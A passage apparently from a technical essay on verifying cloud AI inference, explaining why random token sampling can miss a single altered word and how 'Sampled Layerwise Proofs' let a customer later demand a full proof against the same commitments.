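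Checking the choice of tokens does not solve this either. If the provider changed one word in a 300-token summary, 105 random samples would miss the change 70% of the time, even without retries. Such a change could reverse the meaning of a sentence about liability, for example by replacing the word "not".

A customer therefore has good reason to rely on sampling for routine traffic and to ask for a full proof when an answer matters. Sampled Layerwise Proofs allows this in principle, because the provider can later prove all the remaining chunks against the same commitments. The contract would have to require the provider to keep the intermediate values until the customer decides whether to ask for a full proof.
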